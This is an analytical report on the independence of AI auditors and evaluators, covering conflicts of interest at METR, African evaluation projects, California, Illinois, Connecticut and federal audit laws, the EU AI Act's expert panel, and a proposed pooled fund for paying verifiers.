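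METR's refusal of company money addresses a different part of the criticism by removing the threat that a company will cancel a payment. Donors, friendships and the need for future access could still influence METR. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable personal ties to a client might have to step aside. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. This test is broader than AEF-1's checklist, but METR itself still applies it.

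Disclosure cannot remove the worry that evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access to a company. Independent repeat checks would do more, as they did for pollution auditors in Gujarat, but a second evaluator would also need the company to grant access.

### Doubts in Washington

Some White House officials and AI executives also think existing evaluators are too close to the leading AI companies. Curi reports that critics have singled out METR staff for these ties and for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent much of its money and effort on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

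One of Curi's examples is the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. A lead outside investigator is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Nobody should expect an investigator to disclose an appointment that did not yet exist, but the timing doesn't fully remove the concern, because talks about a board seat can begin earlier. Curi reports no evidence that they did or that the marriage affected a finding.

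The two complaints suggest opposite biases. Friendship with company staff could make an evaluator too lenient, while a strong belief that AI threatens humanity could make it exaggerate the danger. METR's reviews of Anthropic do not clearly fit either pattern. In March, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and in May it said that Anthropic had not supported a reassuring conclusion. Two reviews are too few to rule out either bias. The two pressures could also partly cancel out, which outsiders would mistake for balance.

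Effective altruism's influence may be easier to see in the choice of subjects. All four of OpenAI's first assessments deal with whether models behave as intended and whether the company can detect misbehaviour, and none is about discrimination in hiring or welfare decisions. OpenAI chose this focus, and these risks are important, but people with a different background might have asked for at least one assessment of another subject.

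The proposed alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Businesses such as the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients, so they may want repeat work. Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations leave out important matters, such as how often models create software vulnerabilities, a criticism that could also help the company sell its services. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Competitors would have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them and to learn each other's secrets.

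### Who controls the computers

Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest needs computing power and a model to test. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it requires. They searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025 and found twelve that met their criteria. Three researchers independently classified each project using public documents, then discussed their disagreements.

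| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of the African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, in one case with African partners | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal in two, not assessed in two |
| African teams | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| African teams | African teams in part | 1 | Partial |
| African teams | African teams | 2 | High |
| African teams | The teams ran no models | 2 | Limited to their own critique or review |

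African teams that controlled the design of their tests were still at most partly independent unless they also controlled the resources. For example, Masakhane, an African research community, designed a set of tests called Uhura but used free credits from OpenAI to test models that included OpenAI's own. Even without interference from OpenAI in the results, the project was limited, because the researchers could test only what the companies' ordinary interfaces let them see and had no documented right to more credits when the next model came out.

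High independence did not always require much money. SAfriSenti, a South African project, combined a university's own hardware with paid cloud services and had no outside funding. It relied on volunteers to label the data, which limited its size.

To see whether the pattern was limited to Africa, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. They coded 29 cases of an institute taking part in one of these tests. In each test, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

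Kenya's role grew during 2025. Its staff labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili in a February exercise, and by July they were writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But the institute leading the exercise ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. Canada, a much richer country, also has no record of running models in any of the exercises, so national income cannot fully explain which countries run them. By contrast, the EU's AI Office ran tests in July that others had designed.

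The scoring tools illustrate a drawback of this division of work. In the July exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the tool, and India had no institute in the exercise. The study does not show that the division of work caused the errors.

Adan and colleagues include the ability to run and repeat tests in their definition of independence, so its link with control over resources is partly true by definition. The twelve projects are the ones with enough public documents to study, and those documents cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. The study also counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, on the assumption that the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. The Ugandan group Sunbird AI used such a grant for one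 of the two projects rated highly independent. We therefore can't infer much from that rating about what Sunbird might avoid publishing if it needed the same foundation to pay for its next study.

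## Laws and payment schemes meant to keep AI auditors independent

METR and the four assessors at OpenAI work by invitation, which a company can withdraw. In 2026 several American states began to give AI auditors a legal role instead. The new laws mostly let the audited company choose its auditor. Where anyone has the power to approve or remove auditors, it is mostly officials who have it.

### Three states and a federal bill

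California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which AI companies do not have to hire. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria and its procedures for suspending an IVO.

An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the result. Every year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. It does not have to publish its findings about any AI system.

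The second law covers more auditors. From 2029, under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work, and nobody on the audit team may negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. The ban on job negotiations would have excluded one evaluator from METR's November assessment of Anthropic, who was in talks about a job at the company.

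An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that ban, so an auditor can write a mild report and start negotiating for a job there within days. They kept a rule that excludes people from an audit if they worked on its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law does not require either of them to publish it.

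Illinois became the first state to make audits compulsory when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and build the models that require the most computation. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. No state body approves auditors, so a developer can hire any competent auditor that meets these conditions.

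The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety planning and disclosure. This largely means checking whether the developer follows its own published plan for catastrophic risks, so a developer with a weak plan could still pass. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and it makes the redactions itself. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, even if they ask for the report. But another clause exempts any unredacted audit reports they hold from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

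Connecticut chose a small verification pilot as part of a much broader law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026), also known as HB 5222. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill summary (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers, and a separate policy institute must evaluate the programme. Pluribus News reports in *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* that the pilot will run for four years and let companies earn seals of approval. Participation is voluntary, but companies have a reason to join. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that verification can also give them "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

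The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than any of these laws. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and had not passed by October. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year, much as in Illinois. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an assessment every six months from an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce.

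The bill's rules on losing a licence resemble the reclaimable payment in Bova et al.'s model. The department must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified proves to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. An IVO can avoid this by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. As in Bova et al.'s model, IVOs would also have a reason to report faults they are unsure about, because the listed grounds for revocation do not specifically include false alarms.

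### Pressure from officials

The American texts protect auditors' independence from companies much more carefully than their independence from governments. SB 813 requires independence from "the party being assessed", and the FRONTIER Act requires independence from the AI industry. AB 1405 also excludes auditors with any "other interest or relationship" likely to impair their objectivity, which might cover a government contract, but its specific rules are about the audited company.

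Officials could most easily pressure an auditor through their power to remove it. Under SB 813, the agency must consider conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. That wording could cover an auditor that committed fraud or one that embarrassed the governor. SB 813 leaves any right of appeal to procedures the agency has yet to write. AB 1405 gives registered auditors more protection by guaranteeing them written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem before removal.

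The FRONTIER Act would give officials even more discretion. It defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would apply that test, and expert panels would advise on licences. Two honest officials could easily weigh the benefits of a new model differently, so an IVO could lose its licence after a change of administration even if its work had not changed.

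Illinois protects its auditors best from this kind of pressure, apparently as a side effect of doing so little. The state does not license auditors, so it has no licence to revoke. But an auditor's next contract depends entirely on the developer.

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, creates a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. The European Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone, which, as worded, includes the Commission and national governments.

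Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. The public's right to complain under Article 85 has the same weakness, although the Commission would find it more awkward to dismiss a warning from experts it had chosen itself. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish the alert, so the public might never learn that the Commission had dismissed it.

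The panel depends on the Commission to obtain confidential information and has no right of its own to enter a company. The rules probably protect its members' freedom to reach their own conclusions better than their chances of another term. Even with a ban on instructions, an expert can still guess what the Commission would like to hear.

| Law | Who approves the auditor or expert | Who chooses | Who pays | What becomes public | Who can remove |
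|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | The criteria for IVOs; no duty to publish findings | The agency |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the agency | Usually the company | Usually the company | The auditor's registration details | The agency, after notice and a chance to contest |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | The developer | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | The developer can hire someone else |
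| EU AI Act, Articles 68 and 90 | The Commission | The Commission | Public funds | Experts' declarations of interests | Left to further Commission rules |

### What happened to credit ratings

Kalkar and colleagues think that none of this will work well while companies choose and pay their evaluators. Their main cautionary example is the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency to grade them. A bank that did not get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could try another, so agencies that wanted the business had a reason to be generous. Investors relied on the grades, and many top-rated securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

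The way credit rating agencies were paid cannot explain their whole failure, since an agency with no conflict of interest could still have misjudged the housing market. The comparison is useful mostly because the American government had officially designated these agencies. Under SB 813, AI auditors will also be officially designated, and the companies they audit will select and pay them. A company will also have a reason to look for a favourable auditor, because if someone sues it over harm, courts may treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

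SB 813 does forbid fees that depend on the result, but that rule would not have stopped the banks from going elsewhere.

### How the pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a common fund and lose the power to choose. The scheme would run as follows.

1. A law requires companies whose AI systems need evaluation to pay a fee in advance. The fee rises with the expected workload, and smaller firms pay less.
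2. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs and for what kind of work. A group approved to test AI tutors, for example, could not automatically test hacking skills.
3. A separately governed administrator holds the money. Qualified IVOs bid for each job with a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
4. An allocation committee first rejects inadequate plans, then compares costs. It can also rotate the work among qualified IVOs. The company may object to a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it cannot pick a replacement.
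5. The IVO runs its tests. If the company withholds information, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The IVO can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company cannot pass by hiding records.
6. The administrator pays when the IVO reaches agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence. The fee does not rise or fall with the number of faults.
7. The company and the oversight body receive the full report, and the public gets a statement of the result and its limits. If the company disputes a finding, other IVOs review it at the fund's expense.
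8. The oversight body later checks some evaluations at random, as well as important ones and those that attract credible complaints. An IVO that repeatedly does poor work can lose its status.

The administrator would not see the findings, which would make it harder to punish an IVO for an unwelcome result. However, the oversight body would still see everything, and its quality reviews would influence which IVOs get later work.

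The fund would have five accounts. One would pay for evaluations, presumably the largest need. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and disputes, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto that spending. The other three would cover public reporting, administration, and grants for shared methods and new evaluators.

The four people who wrote the paper have an interest in the outcome. All of them belong to organisations that work on AI or its evaluation, including the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence. They want IVOs to examine both catastrophic risks and how schools, employers and others use AI, and two of them run a project that develops methods for this kind of work. A fund with grants for new methods could benefit them. This is a reason to check their proposed division of the money, but it does not weaken the case against letting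 companies choose.

### What the models had and lacked

The fund borrows pieces from several institutions, none of which has tested the whole design.

The method of collecting money comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American non-profit that oversees the auditors of public companies. Federal law requires those companies and stockbrokers to fund the board, and they face legal action if they do not pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees the board. The fees pay for supervision, but companies still hire their own auditors, and Kalkar and colleagues want to change that.

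Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a financial firm. The firm pays, but either it or the authority may appoint the reviewer. Having the authority appoint the reviewer is close to what the fund would do in a dispute, but letting the firm do it brings back much of the old conflict of interest.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is the model that best addresses pressure from government. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly. Separate committees, independent of the sponsors and of each other, oversee and review the research. The two sponsors often have opposite interests in the results, so either would probably notice if the institute favoured the other. An AI fund that mixed public and company money might gain some of this protection, unless the government wanted its AI companies to succeed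 as much as the companies did.

Meta's Oversight Board shows how a trust can protect people from dismissal without securing their institution's funding. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust and has since added more. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and trustees must consent before a contract ends early. Meta cannot take the money back, but it can decline to send the next payment. This is why Kalkar and colleagues want companies' contributions to be compulsory.

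The closest working arrangement is probably Gujarat's current pollution audit scheme, which still lacked re-checks in 2019. The fund's random quality reviews would fill that gap if someone paid for them every year, but they may be the easiest part to cut when money is short.

### One fault under three payment schemes

A hypothetical example shows what each arrangement changes. A company's model has a serious fault, and three qualified auditors could examine it for $1 million. Ash has a 90% chance of finding and reporting the fault, Birch 60% and Cedar 30%. Everyone in the business knows their reputations.

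| Arrangement | Auditor chosen | Chance of an adverse report |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays | Cedar | 30% |
| A government department chooses and wants to find the fault | Ash | 90% |
| A government department chooses and already uses the model | Cedar | 30% |
| A pooled fund rotates the work | Each in turn | 60% on average |
| The pooled fund, after Cedar loses its status | Ash or Birch | 75% on average |

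The pooled fund does worse than a department that wants the truth, but its results no longer depend on what the company or the department wants. Those results improve if quality reviews remove the weakest auditor. Giving every job to Ash would improve them further, but then no rival could check Ash's work.

Suppose Birch gets the job and reports the fault. If the company hired Birch, it owes the $1 million but can switch to Cedar next year, so Birch could lose a client by doing its job. Under rules like those in Illinois, the public would see a summary and the parts of the report that the company did not redact.

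The company cannot replace Birch if a department hired it. How the department handles the report depends on the contract and on whether the finding embarrasses the department. It would probably publish the report quickly if it wanted to fine the company, but if it had just bought the model, it could delay the report and decline to renew Birch's contract.

Under the pooled fund, Birch gets its money and keeps its place in the rotation. If the company disputes Birch's finding, the administrator asks another qualified auditor to review it, and the only others are Ash and Cedar. Either might gain future work if Birch lost its status, but might also go easy on Birch because Birch could be the one reviewing its audits next year. The fund needs more than three good auditors for its dispute reviews to be much fairer than competitors judging each other.

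### A more cautious proposal from evaluators

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published ten months earlier, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit, but their main recommendations do not settle on one. They want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. AB 1405 includes a waiting period for only one direction.

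The proposal also includes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting oversight board. It could withdraw auditors' accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Auditors should be free from political as well as commercial influence under the proposal, though approving the standards would give officials some influence.

The two papers disagree more about what auditors should examine. Brundage and colleagues would examine an AI company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. They propose four levels of assurance, the lowest of which reflects the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular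 system in a particular use, because a model that drafts emails safely may still be unfair when an employer uses it to screen applicants.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has many contributors from organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI. They know which forms of access matter, but they would also benefit from demand for audits. That may explain why the paper is more specific about access than about who should pay, although the evidence on payment is also thinner.

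### Safe harbours for auditors and for companies

Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, which are legal promises that good-faith research will not lead to lawsuits or loss of access. An auditor would have to follow established best practices to qualify, so that one that carelessly approved a dangerous system could still be sued.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, offered more protection. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would help honest IVOs publish harsh reports without fearing lawsuits from companies, but it would apparently protect careless IVOs too.

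Lawmakers have also offered legal protection to the companies that auditors examine. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an early version that would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. This would have made a lenient certificate worth a great deal of money. The enacted law treats an audit as only one piece of evidence, so companies have less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

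Neither kind of protection would cover everything that has happened to outside researchers. A promise by AI companies not to sue would not have stopped *Hines v. Stamos*, because social media users brought that case. A state law could not prevent a visa ban. If only accredited auditors qualify, a non-profit that tests a chatbot on its own initiative would still be unprotected, although it may need protection most because it has no contract with the company.

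### Who sponsored the polls

Supporters of IVOs often cite public opinion. In a 2025 poll by Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs and 70% called them an important first step, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's official source. Fathom also publicly welcomed Connecticut's law, and one of its staff contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

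Quinnipiac University, which has no such role in these bills, found that 86% of respondents favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers even if they slowed development. This makes it plausible that outside checks are popular in general, but it is weaker evidence of support for IVOs, because a person can support independent standards and still object to a verifier that the company pays. Most respondents to the Fathom poll had probably never thought about IVOs before, so the description they heard may have considerably affected their answers.

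### Cost, small organisations and political control

Companies object that audits would be expensive and intrusive. Industry critics of the June draft attacked its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Testing advanced models is expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used about $400,000 in credits for running OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

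Costs this high are a stronger argument for a fund than against audits, since few evaluators could investigate OpenAI without its help. Large developers could also afford them. If two assessments a year cost $4 million, a company at Illinois's revenue threshold of $500 million would spend 0.8% of its revenue on them. Cost is a more serious objection for the schools, clinics and small firms that Kalkar and colleagues eventually want to cover, even with lower fees.

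Registration fees could be a bigger problem for small non-profits. California's agency estimated that a 2025 version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole estimate, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a non-profit with five staff might have to cut one job to pay it.

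Kalkar and colleagues suggest lighter paperwork for small IVOs, grants for new ones, and joint bids in which a large group takes responsibility for several specialists. These would help, though a small group that always works under a large one could come to depend on the larger group for income. Connecticut's limit of five verifiers leaves small groups even less room, at least during the pilot.

AB 1405 probably would not directly affect watchdogs that work for themselves. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, and it restricts only audits related to state law. Without registering, Lighthouse Reports could still analyse a welfare model and AI Forensics could still count a chatbot's images. But they face an indirect risk, because once a state has approved some evaluators, a company may dismiss everyone else as unqualified.

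Political control is the hardest objection to answer, because somebody has to decide who qualifies. California's SB 813 first gave that decision to the elected attorney general, then to a new specialised commission, and in its final version to an agency within the governor's administration. Kalkar and colleagues would allow a non-governmental body, partly to insulate it from changes of government and limits on public salaries. But a public authority would still approve the fund's budget, and the paper leaves political and ideological conflicts mostly to future research.

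The criticism of METR in Washington shows how difficult it could be to judge an auditor's independence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could refuse METR a licence for lacking independence from the industry. METR's social ties to AI companies' staff might justify that refusal, or they might be an excuse to exclude a group whose warnings the administration disliked. Requiring the official to publish the reasons and apply the same test to every applicant would help outsiders tell which it was, particularly if METR could appeal to someone the administration did not appoint.
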